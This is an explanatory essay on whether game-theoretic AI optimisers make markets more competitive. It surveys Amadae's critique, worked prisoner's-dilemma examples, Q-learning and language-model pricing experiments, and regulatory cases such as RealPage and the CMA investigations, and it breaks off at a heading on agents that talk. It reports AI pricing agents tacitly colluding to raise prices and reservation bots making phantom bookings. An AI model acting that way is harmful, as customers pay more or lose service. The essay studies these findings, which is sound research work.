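# Whether AI systems that optimise strategically make markets, militaries and platforms more competitive

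## The claim and how it can be tested

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann developed it in the 1940s with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, starting from parlour games such as poker. American military planners soon used it to think about nuclear war, and economists and political scientists applied it to markets, voting, arms control and the theory of government. Its standard player is a "strategic rational actor", someone who ranks outcomes by a single number and picks whatever raises that number most, given what others are likely to do.

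Software can now act as a strategic optimiser, which means it maximises its own score while taking account of what others will do. The institution that uses it (a firm, an armed force or a platform) chooses the score. Whether such programs make the institutions themselves more competitive is a newer question, and the boldest answer came from a podcast.

In January 2026 S. M. Amadae, a political theorist at the University of Helsinki, talked to Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on technology's effects on society. The notes to the episode, *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (Center for Humane Technology, 2026), present game theory as a human invention that people can unlearn, and AI as its "ultimate agent". According to the notes, once AI is fully entangled in everything, people might be permanently stuck in a world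 that runs on game theory.

The argument is that people built game theory for particular problems and later mistook it for a law of nature. (The line "This is not an invention, this is a discovery" appears under Amadae's name in the Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, but she is describing the view she rejects.) On this account, once some people act on the theory, the rest have to follow or lose to them. Harris sees this in pickup artistry, in politicians who say whatever tested best, and in A/B testing, where engineers show users two versions of a product and keep the one that holds them longer. He says AI speeds up all such competition, corporate or military: "AI arms every other arms race". Amadae adds that governments already believe they are in a race for AI, that the AI itself "is programmed to be a strategic rational actor", and that each reinforces the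 other.

Much of this predates the podcast. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, a model in game theory, in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a military think tank. *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae, 2015) traces its spread from there into arms control, contracts and the theory of the state. One of Amadae's examples is the sale of a car. In Adam Smith's kind of liberalism, buyer and seller both want the exchange and neither would rob the other. In the game-theoretic version, each would most like to leave with both the car and the money, and only the threat of punishment keeps them honest. Amadae thinks this version spreads because students absorb it in class and officials design institutions for people who would cheat. In an interview, Weird Economies' *The Game at War with the World*, she calls the process self-fulfilling, because people whom an institution treats as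 cheats have little room to act otherwise.

### Two sellers

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects whom the police question separately, but two shops can face the same dilemma. Each sets a high or a low price, once, without knowing the other's choice. Their profits are as follows.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 0, B earns 18 |
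| **A prices low** | A earns 18, B earns 0 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If seller B prices high, seller A earns 18 by pricing low and 10 by pricing high. If B prices low, A earns 4 by pricing low and nothing by pricing high. A therefore earns more by pricing low whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both price low and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had priced high.

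When both sellers price low, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. A seller that returned to the high price alone would see its profit fall from 4 to 0. Both pricing high is not an equilibrium, because either seller could raise its profit from 10 to 18 by switching to the low price alone. Promising beforehand to price high doesn't change this, because the profits stay the same. Amadae stresses that a player in a true prisoner's dilemma defects even when certain that the other will cooperate.

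That certainty makes a good test of whether people are in the dilemma. Suppose A's owner dislikes breaking faith so much that undercutting alone, which earns 18 in cash, feels worth only 8, and B's owner feels the same. Then both pricing high is an equilibrium (10 beats 8), and so is both pricing low (4 still beats 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, and its outcome depends on trust. Someone who saw only the cash could not tell the two games apart. Amadae's main complaint about the usual teaching is that it equates payoffs with cash, which makes prisoner's dilemmas seem to be everywhere. Her remedy, to cooperate if the other side does, depends on the same distinction between payoffs and cash.

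When sellers cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. Competition law exists largely to keep sellers competing even when they would all earn more by cooperating. More competition is therefore sometimes good, and calling a system "cooperative" is not very informative unless we specify who it cooperates with and at whose expense. Strategic sellers also don't always compete on price, because when the same sellers face each other repeatedly, a purely selfish one may earn the most by keeping its price high.

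### What the claim could mean

Amadae, Harris and Raskin run together at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The most modest version of the claim is about behaviour, and holds that an AI will undercut, bluff or escalate more than a person would in the same position. A laboratory experiment can test this if it also includes human participants. An AI that undercuts nine times in ten supports the claim only if people with the same profits at stake do so less often.

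A broader claim is that AI makes the whole institution, meaning the firm or army together with its staff, rivals and customers, more competitive than it was when people made the decisions. An institution's competitiveness can differ from the AI's own. A ruthless pricing agent may change nothing if a manager always overrules it, while a harmless-looking one may lead everyone else to compete harder. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how this second effect could start. When employers introduce screening software, candidates adjust their résumés, recruiters recalibrate their criteria and personnel departments rewrite their procedures, so the software is soon operating in conditions it wasn't built for. This is a position paper, and the example is a plausible mechanism rather than a measurement. Measuring the effect would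 require comparing institutions before and after they adopt the AI, alongside similar ones that did not.

Lock-in is the further claim that the change becomes hard to reverse. The two shops are a small example, since neither can abandon the low price on its own without losing everything. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the same people with the same incentives can usually settle into several stable arrangements, some much worse than others. A powerful optimiser can move them from one to another, and habits, network effects and dependence on the new infrastructure can then make it hard to go back. Testing this would require removing the AI and seeing whether the old conduct returned. That is fairly easy in a simulated market but nearly impossible in an economy, so evidence about lock-in will probably remain scarcer than evidence about the rest of the claim.

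Amadae's own position is also least clear on this point. In *Prisoners of Reason*, she holds that agents can "freely opt out" of the race to the bottom, which seems hard to reconcile with their being permanently stuck. In StationLM's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), a machine transcript of the podcast, she partly reconciles the two by saying that individuals can step out fairly easily, but policy-makers with years of training in strategic thinking cannot, and AI will amplify what they already believe.

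### Four possible causes

Suppose that an AI seller does undercut more than people do. It still matters why, because each explanation points to a different repair.

The objective may be to blame: somebody told the system to maximise its own profit. To find out, keep the system and the game and change only the score. An agent scored on the sum of both sellers' profits gets 20 for matching a high price and 18 for undercutting it. Against a low price it gets 18 for staying high and 8 for going low. Staying high now dominates, with no change to the market and no lesson in ethics. (The customers are worse off, as before.)

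The cause may instead be the training. Testing this means comparing different models, or one model at different stages of its development, under the same instruction and the same table. If a model sets high prices before its developers train it on commercial tasks and low prices afterwards, the change comes from the training, because the instruction stayed the same.

Alternatively, the rules of the game may fully explain the undercutting. If people, or a crude fixed program, undercut as often as the AI does under the same rules, then the AI adds little except speed. Another test is to keep the AI and change the rules. For example, if a trade association fined a lone undercutter 9, its gain would fall from 18 to 9. Matching a rival's high price earns 10, so a selfish agent that expected its rival to price high would price high too.

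Selection by deployers is the easiest explanation to miss because it works even when no individual system changes. Suppose that in a large market half the agents always price high, half always price low, and they are paired at random. The high-pricers earn 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. The low-pricers earn 18 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 11. Firms that copy whatever earned most will drop the high-pricers, and the market will become competitive even though nobody trained or instructed an agent to compete. Harris makes a similar argument about people in the podcast, saying that competitive institutions promote those who do not mind playing a perverse game. Testing the explanation for AI would require evidence about the systems that firms tried and abandoned, which firms have little reason to publish.

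An experimenter can vary the objective, the training and the rules one at a time, but in the field they usually change together, along with selection. If a firm reports higher profits after buying an AI, that is therefore very little evidence of which factor was responsible.

### How far anybody programs an AI to be strategic

No engineer has to write the prisoner's dilemma into an AI system for it to behave like a player in one. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, does the job with much less. At each step the program observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Training adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the expected total

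*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a pricing algorithm the state might be last week's prices, the action this week's price and the reward this week's profit. Prices that earned more become more likely. The algorithm needs no notion of a rival, let alone of betrayal.

Such a system fits Amadae's portrait of the strategic actor fairly well. In Amadae's view, payoffs in applied game theory reflect outcomes but not how they came about. They track something an observer can measure, often something players can transfer to one another, with cash as the default. Weekly profit meets every part of that description. Breaking a promise to the shop across the road does not affect weekly profit unless it costs money later.

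The portrait is also wrong in another respect. In the standard set-up *P* is fixed, meaning that the world may be uncertain but does not change in response to the policy. Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers wrongly treat other agents as patterns in the environment to predict, when those agents are also making choices and will choose differently once the system is deployed. The probabilities then depend on the policy, and the system is in a game that its training never represented. Amadae thinks that AI has absorbed too much game theory, whereas Trivedi and colleagues think that its makers have used too little, but both expect trouble. In an imagined San Francisco of 2027, Trivedi and colleagues describe rival reservation programs that learn to make phantom bookings and restaurant programs that overbook in response. Every program meets its objective, but hundreds of people go without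 dinner beside empty tables.

Language models are an even harder fit. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a vast amount of human text, which includes both textbooks that recommend defection and many novels about loyalty. They then adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly, often using a reward model, a second network trained to predict those ratings. After that, they use further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that passes tests. Only this last stage closely resembles the pricing algorithm's training, and it seldom rewards the model for a rival's loss. When someone turns the model into an agent with tools, memory or money, their instructions add another objective, such as running a shop to maximise profit.

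So "programmed to be a strategic rational actor" describes an algorithm that learns prices from profit fairly well, but a language model only loosely. A language model agent that undercuts its rivals may be drawing on the textbooks, on its task training or on an instruction to make money, and in the last case the institution that deployed it did the programming. Amadae would probably accept much of this. In StationLM's transcript she says there is no reason to be stuck with the orthodox kind of strategic rationality, so her claim is about how people build AI at present.

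### Does learning the theory make people defect?

The idea that people who encounter strategic reasoning start to reason that way themselves predates the worry about AI, and psychologists and economists have tested it on economists and economics students. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, collected several studies, their own and other people's, in which economists behaved more selfishly than others. In the best-known result, economics students playing a prisoner's dilemma defected 60% of the time and students of other subjects 39% (Mind Hacks, *Does studying economics make you more selfish?*, 2013). The gap remained after controlling for sex, a possible explanation because more men study economics and men had behaved more selfishly in such games.

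Etzioni (2015), reviewing this literature, reports that far more of the economics students justified their choice simply by the rules of the game, without appealing to fairness. This fits Amadae's case better than the percentages do. He also describes an experiment by Carter and Irons with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Economics students were much more likely to offer their partner a small share.

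Economics students may be less cooperative because of the course, or because selfish people choose to enrol. Frank and colleagues concede that a difference between the groups cannot settle which, since economists may have been more self-interested to begin with. Carter and Irons concluded that economists are "born, not made". Frey and Meier (2003) quote this conclusion when they call the literature "much less uniform" than Frank and colleagues suggest. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, accept that economics students talk and play games less cooperatively, but they also looked at behaviour outside the games. There, as quoted by Frey and Meier, they found economists "substantially more cooperative" than their counterparts in other subjects.

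The 21-point gap is decent evidence that economics students play this game differently, weaker evidence that their teachers caused the difference, and almost no evidence of how they treat their neighbours. Amadae's observation that her Finnish students just cooperate, while foreign students are readier to take advantage, is weaker still. She says in the podcast that these were classroom simulations, not experiments, and living in a high-trust country would produce the same pattern as a lack of exposure to game theory.

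Something slighter than a degree course may be enough to change how people play. In *The Name of the Game*, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had people play the same dilemma under two names. Roughly two thirds cooperated at the start when it was called the Community Game, and roughly one third when it was called the Wall Street Game. Acquaintances' predictions about each player had little bearing on the results. The payoffs were identical, so they cannot explain the difference. Language models learned from text that associates Wall Street and communities with very different behaviour, so an experimenter who tells a model that it is a ruthless trader gives it a cue about how to behave as well as a set of payoffs.

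AI researchers can at least separate the effects of selection from those of training more easily than researchers who study undergraduates, because they can copy a model, train one copy and leave the other unchanged.

### The reply on behalf of game theory

Many game theorists would reject this premise. A reader commenting beneath the Center for Humane Technology's article argues that game theory quantifies how much better cooperation would be and explains why people who cannot enforce trust so often fail to cooperate, but does not prescribe non-cooperation. As a point about the mathematics, this is correct. In the table of the two shops, for example, each seller loses 6 by not trusting the other.

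In a more formal version of the reply, which appears in the notes to Amadae's book, the game theorist Ken Binmore observes that the payoffs can include a player's concern for others. Roger Myerson defends the pessimism as a design choice. Theorists assume egoists to find institutions that might work well even when egoists fill them, and they are not recommending egoism by doing so.

Amadae answers that practice differs from the official theory. Modellers could include concern for others in the payoffs, but they mostly use money because it is easy to observe and calculate with. Students who hear that defection is the only rational choice then learn it as a rule of conduct, even though the theory allows other payoffs. The point about modelling seems fair, but studies disagree about the effect on students. AI makes the dispute more concrete because a developer has to choose the payoffs. Game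 theory allows the developer to enter either a seller's own profit, which produces the undercutter in the table, or the sum of both sellers' profits, which produces a seller that holds its price.

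## Learning algorithms that set prices

The two shops undercut each other because they set their prices only once. Real shops set prices again and again, so each shop also has to consider how its price today will affect its rival's price tomorrow.

### Why selfish sellers can keep prices high

Suppose both shops price high until one of them prices low, and from then on both price low for ever. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a pound of profit next week counts for γ pounds today. A seller that keeps its price high earns

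10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ).

A seller that undercuts earns 18 once and 4 in every later week, which comes to

18 + 4γ/(1 − γ).

Pricing high is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14γ, and therefore

γ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) ≈ 0.57.

When γ is 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 100 to the seller and undercutting is worth 54. When γ is 0.5, the seller is impatient enough to undercut, because undercutting is worth 22 and keeping the price high is worth only 20.

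Permanent punishment is harsher than necessary to deter undercutting. A seller gains 8 once by undercutting, then loses 6 in each week of low prices that follows. One week of punishment is never enough to deter it, but two weeks are if γ is at least about 0.76.

None of this guarantees high prices, because both shops pricing low every week is still an equilibrium. Human sellers might reach the more profitable equilibrium by meeting and agreeing on a price, which is illegal. Economists wanted to know whether two programs could reach it by tacit collusion, that is, without any agreement, when each had learned only from its own profits.

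### Q-learning

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation *s* and a column for every price *a* it could charge. Each cell, *Q*(*s*, *a*), holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards. After each round the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

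new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *r* is the profit it has just earned, and max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest value in the row for the new situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single round can move the estimate.

Suppose both shops priced high last week, and shop A's cell for undercutting in that situation holds 150. A undercuts and earns 18, but a price war follows, and the highest value in the row for a price war is 80. With a learning rate α of 0.15 and a discount factor γ of 0.95, the cell's new value is 0.85 × 150 + 0.15 × (18 + 0.95 × 80), or 141.6. The value of undercutting has dropped a little, and further price wars will lower it again.

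A program that always charged the price with the highest estimated value would learn nothing about the others. Designers therefore make it explore by charging random prices, often at first and rarely later. Mathematicians can prove that a program learning alone finds the best policy under certain conditions, but the proof fails when two programs learn at once, because each program's environment changes as the other learns.

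### The experiment that started the debate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two Q-learning programs into a simulated market. Each sold a product that cost 1 to make, and a price cut drew some of the rival's customers but never all of them. If the sellers had competed only once, the equilibrium price would have been about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.93. The programs could choose among 15 prices spanning that range and a little beyond. Each program's strategy depended on both prices from the previous round, which made 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, a table of 3,375 cells. The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

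They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across a wide range of learning rates and exploration speeds it lay between 70% and 90%, and in the setting they examined most closely it averaged 85%. For the two shops, 85% would mean earning 9.1 each, where competition would leave them with 4.

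The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Collusion among people seems to decline more sharply as sellers are added. In older laboratory experiments, human sellers often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours. However, Calvano and colleagues cite later experiments in which groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs.

High prices could mean only that the programs had not learned that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round while the other followed its learned strategy. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it, typically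 by 3 to 4%. Programs that put little weight on future profits priced almost competitively, with a gain of 16% when γ was 0.35, and so did programs with no memory. The theory of repeated games predicts roughly this pattern, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to reward cooperation and punish defection.

The result is awkward for Amadae's claim. The programs had a purely selfish objective, and a single round in this market would have produced low prices. Yet they competed less than the one-shot game predicts, and customers paid more as a result. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the high prices but have cast considerable doubt on the punishment.

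### Is the learning too slow?

In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues explored, the programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, although prices started rising well before then. A shop that changed its price daily would need more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds, and one that changed it every minute would need about 590 days. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on whether people hand pricing over to software, accepts that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market.

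A firm can train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learns is mostly specific to the rival it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, and the new pairs needed tens of thousands of further rounds to recover part of the loss. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the exercise with learning switched off. Their original pairs had kept prices about 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 13% for the new pairs.

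A better reply is that firms may not use Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) attributes the slow learning to the method. Q-learning has to estimate a value for every price in every situation, and it can't learn to collude while it explores, because a rival that sets prices at random isn't punishing undercutting. More advanced algorithms in the same kind of market learned collusive strategies much faster, and each strategy was the best response to the other. They did so only in some runs, so the results show that slow learning is not a permanent barrier to collusion but are weak evidence of how often firms would see it.

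### Are the high prices a strategy or a mistake?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also re-examined the punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same pattern after a forced price cut. When they instead forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the pairs, as if the first program had cheated. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction in the same market. Programs following a strict enough rule might punish any departure from the usual price, but that would be an odd rule for a cartel.

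Their explanation is almost mechanical. In about nine out of ten pairs, the two finished strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same result for 92% of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. They had also considered the mechanical explanation, but doubted it because after a small forced price cut both programs lowered their prices further before raising them. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how to interpret the same behaviour.

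A better test of whether punishment keeps prices up seems to be how much a seller could earn by deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that undercutting for one round lost money in 92% of their pairs of programs. But they calculated the best possible plan against each program's partner, allowing for the partner's reactions, and it raised profit by 17.5% on average. If punishment were keeping prices up, no such profitable plan should exist. They also matched the programs with a grim-trigger opponent, which cooperates until it is undercut and then keeps prices low permanently, and 77% of the programs undercut it within four rounds.

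Calvano and colleagues had found much less room for improvement. In the setting they examined most closely, about half of their sessions were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single-step changes of plan. They also trained their algorithms differently, and when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%. The size of the gap is still uncertain because they retrained so few pairs.

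On this account, prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they discover how to profit from a cut. They are poor strategic optimisers, and a better one might well bring prices down. Prices were also lower when the programs could choose between more finely spaced prices, as real shops can because they price to the penny. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 50 prices over the same range, with the same amount of training, the programs got only 33% of the way to the monopoly price. With 200 prices, they got 23% of the way.

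Other work also suggests that mistakes can lead to high prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison between Q-learning programs that found out what every price would have earned and programs that saw only the result of the price they charged. The better-informed programs ended up with competitive prices and the others with high ones. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports high prices from even simpler software, which has no means of punishing a rival. It estimates how demand responds to price and then charges the best price according to that estimate.

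*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) simulates an example that shows how this happens. A seller charging *p* while its rival charges *q* sells 2.5 − *p* + 0.4*q* units on average, and costs are zero. The competitive price is about 1.56, and the price that maximises the two sellers' joint revenue is about 2.08. Both sellers are "oblivious", meaning that they estimate demand from their own prices and ignore the rival's.

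If the two prices vary independently, each seller correctly finds that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by one unit, and both end up near 1.56. If the prices move together, each rise of 1 seems to reduce sales by only 0.6 units, because the rival's simultaneous rise adds 0.4 back. Customers therefore look less sensitive to price than they are, and the best price appears to be 2.5/(2 × 0.6), or 2.08, which is what a cartel would charge. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, whether a pair of oblivious sellers finished near the competitive price, near the collusive one or somewhere between depended on chance.

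Wu and Zeevi show why sellers are unlikely to keep ignoring their rivals' prices on purpose. An oblivious seller that experiments less than its rival loses money, so each has a reason to experiment more, and with enough experimentation prices return to the competitive level. By then the sellers also bear the cost of constant trial prices. A seller that tracks its rivals' prices avoids that cost and earns strictly more than an oblivious one. Every seller therefore does better by tracking, whatever the others do, and when all of them track, prices are competitive.

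In this model, selection by deployers favours competition, because firms that copied the most profitable software would copy the kind that ends the high prices. But the sellers only maximise their immediate revenue. The model shows that accidental collusion is fragile, and leaves open whether far-sighted software could sustain deliberate collusion.

### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show what happens when firms buy this software. The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied petrol stations that took up algorithmic pricing. They had no record of when each station switched, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often the station changed its prices. In places with two competing stations, margins (price minus cost) rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one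 had, according to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

The contrast matters more than the rise because a lone adopter should have benefited too if the software simply helped a station judge its customers better. The study also comes close to the before-and-after comparison needed to support claims about whole institutions, and the market it examined seems to have become less competitive.

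This evidence calls for caution because stations choose whether to adopt the programs, and inferred adoption dates can be wrong. The margins also don't show whether the programs were punishing each other or making the same mistake, since sales data record the prices stations charged, not how they would have responded to a price cut. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites field evidence that such collusion took a couple of years to appear, much as it does among human sellers.

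*Who Leads and Who Collects* describes two other studies with broadly similar findings. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay found that prices can rise for every seller when only some have faster pricing technology, so higher prices may not always require competing sellers to use matching software.

### When rivals share the software

In the simulations, each program works alone and uses only publicly visible prices. RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, instead pooled private lease data from competing landlords and used it in its recommendations. Because the same company advises these competitors, their rents could be coordinated without separate programs learning to do so.

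The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The terms would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' non-public data to recommend rents, and would allow the company to train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. The settlement wouldn't set rules for other firms that use shared data. In 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May still listed the wider RealPage litigation among the main cases on algorithmic collusion, and noted that the European Commission was conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing.

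In a similar British case, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK competition law, announced on 2 March 2026 that it was investigating Hilton, IHG and Marriott, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. It suspects the hotel chains of sharing sensitive information through a pricing tool run by CoStar, which is also under investigation. The CMA has made no finding against them.

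These cases support the argument about strategic AI less than they first appear to, because the suspected harm comes from what firms put into the software. A human consultant with the same files could do much the same thing, but more slowly.

### If firms delegated their whole strategy

Prices are a small part of what a firm decides. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a 2026 article in *Strategy Science*, examines what would happen if every firm in an industry let an AI agent choose its entire business model. The agents might quickly compete away all the profits, or they might settle into weaker competition that preserves some of them.

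The article uses a mathematical model in which each agent has a catalogue of possible business models, perhaps billions of them, and forecasts how each would perform. The agent chooses the one it expects to give the firm the highest market value, observes the result and updates its forecasts. It never finds out how the business models it rejected would have performed. In time the industry reaches what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which every agent chooses well given its forecasts. Those forecasts are nearly perfect for the business model the agent uses, but may be badly wrong for the rest.

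Suppose each of the two shops has tried the low price only in weeks when the other also priced low, and so believes that a low price always earns 4. Both now price high and earn 10, as they expected. Undercutting would earn 18, but neither has seen that happen, so neither has a reason to try it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the same concept describes their Q-learning pairs.

In the model, such an equilibrium can be very profitable, so handing strategy to AI need not lead to ruinous competition. But it does produce lock-in, because the agents stop trying new business models long before they exhaust the catalogue. A manager can restart the search by adding a new idea to the catalogue, but has little reason to do so if profits are already high enough.

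Amadae and Harris fear that people will be stuck in a contest they would all like to leave. In this model, the firms stay because they are content, though their customers might want them to leave. The result depends on the assumption that only humans can add something new to the catalogue, which might not hold for better AI. The theory also describes a future industry because, according to the article, no known AI system currently runs a firm's strategy from end to end.

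### What competition authorities said in 2026

Competition law has mainly targeted agreements. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes how American law has for over a century banned backroom deals in the expectation that fair prices would follow. When pricing programs never communicate, there is no such deal for regulators to find.

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) starts with the easier cases. Firms break the law if they agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a case the CMA brought in 2016. Passing sensitive information between rivals through a software supplier can also be illegal. Programs that merely react to each other in predictable ways are harder to deal with, because the ban on anticompetitive agreements applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted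 practice", a looser kind of coordination. However, the CMA can open a market investigation and remedy the problem without proving that the firms had any understanding with each other.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treats it as possible that AI systems could learn to coordinate by themselves, and says researchers have reached no consensus. It tells firms to check what data their pricing tools use and to be careful about using the same algorithm as a competitor. It is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion and offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including those that use algorithms.

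France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has considered algorithmic collusion in the context of shopping agents, AI systems that could eventually search, choose and pay on a customer's behalf. *AI agents*, which accompanied the authority's formal opinion of 17 July 2026, reports that companies and institutions it consulted had raised the risk of such collusion. The authority does not regard the risk as new, but thinks it could arise in this kind of commerce if agents began to take part in price negotiations. Such services were not yet available in France. For now, the authority recommends fully enforcing the existing rules and trying guidance before legislation, with any new law made at European level.

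## Language models that set prices and run shops

Q-learning is too slow for a live market because each program starts out knowing nothing. A language model has already been trained on a lot of writing about business and economics, so a firm can start using it with a few sentences of instruction. That removes one of the main reasons for doubting that programs could learn to collude outside a laboratory. Written instructions also make the objective less exact, because the model has to interpret a phrase about profit, whereas a Q-learning program receives a number.

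### Two sellers, two sets of instructions

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested what a model does with such a phrase in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The market has two sellers, a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, set each seller's price for 300 rounds. The economists chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the most profitable price when it was the only seller.

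In each round, each seller's copy of GPT-4 received its instructions, its costs, the results of the last 100 rounds and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It was not told how demand depended on price, or that its rival was also a program. The two copies could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the model's instructions. Both told it to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different prices. The first then repeated the point about profit, adding "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Neither version mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

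Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Under the second, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Under the first, they were substantially higher, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and the sellers' combined profits came close to the monopoly maximum. With 21 runs of each version, the difference in prices is far too large to be due to chance.

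The second version gave the model no new information. When the economists asked fresh copies whether undercutting would sell more, all 20 copies given each version answered yes. The model, the market and the stated objective were also the same, so they don't explain the gap. As with the Community Game and the Wall Street Game, the wording seems to have changed which considerations were most prominent.

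The same thing happened in auctions where two copies of GPT-4 bid for an item they valued equally. They bid well below the item's value when reminded that low bids mean low payments, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of that value. The profit fell to 0.6% when they were instead reminded that high bids win more often.

Newer models also price above the competitive level, though the amount varies. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions, and prices averaged 1.79. That is a profit gain of about 43% on the measure used by Calvano and colleagues, half of what Calvano's Q-learning programs achieved. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model, and again found higher prices under the first version than under the second. But only 5% of the runs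 with the first version went above the monopoly price, and the average under the second version fell below the competitive price. These results support the claim that wording affects prices more strongly than the claim that any language model will overcharge.

### Are the models afraid of a price war?

GPT-4's notes occasionally mention price wars, nearly always as something to avoid, and more often under the first version of the instructions. Avoiding price wars may be one reason for the high prices, but notes are weak evidence of why a model acted, because a model can write down one reason while something else determines its answer.

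Fish and colleagues got around this problem by rewinding their simulations to an early round, replacing the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a sentence recommending undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. They also erased a second set of notes each time, but this can't explain why the price moved in opposite directions. Both changes are modest compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, though each came from inserting one sentence in one round.

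It is less clear that rivals would have started a price war. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price responded to the other's previous price. If one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about one cent in the next round under the first version of the instructions, and by about a fifth of a cent under the second. This is consistent with reward and punishment, as they say, but the punishment would be very mild. The estimate also averages over ordinary price movements and does not show how a seller would react to a determined attempt to undercut it.

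*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested four newer models and tracked what happened after one seller undercut another. Once prices had settled, Anthropic's Claude lowered its price in the round after being undercut only 18% of the time, and Google's Gemini 22%, so occasional undercutting would usually have gone unpunished. As with Q-learning, punishment may matter less to the high prices than it first seemed. The models seem to avoid undercutting because a price war sounds bad, even when their rival is unlikely to start one.

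Fish and colleagues had no human sellers, so none of this directly shows whether language models compete more or less than people. They do cite a study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with strong cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated the gains from undercutting and got into more price wars. If the comparison with language models is fair, a firm that replaces an average manager with one may compete less on price.

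### What happens when the agents can talk

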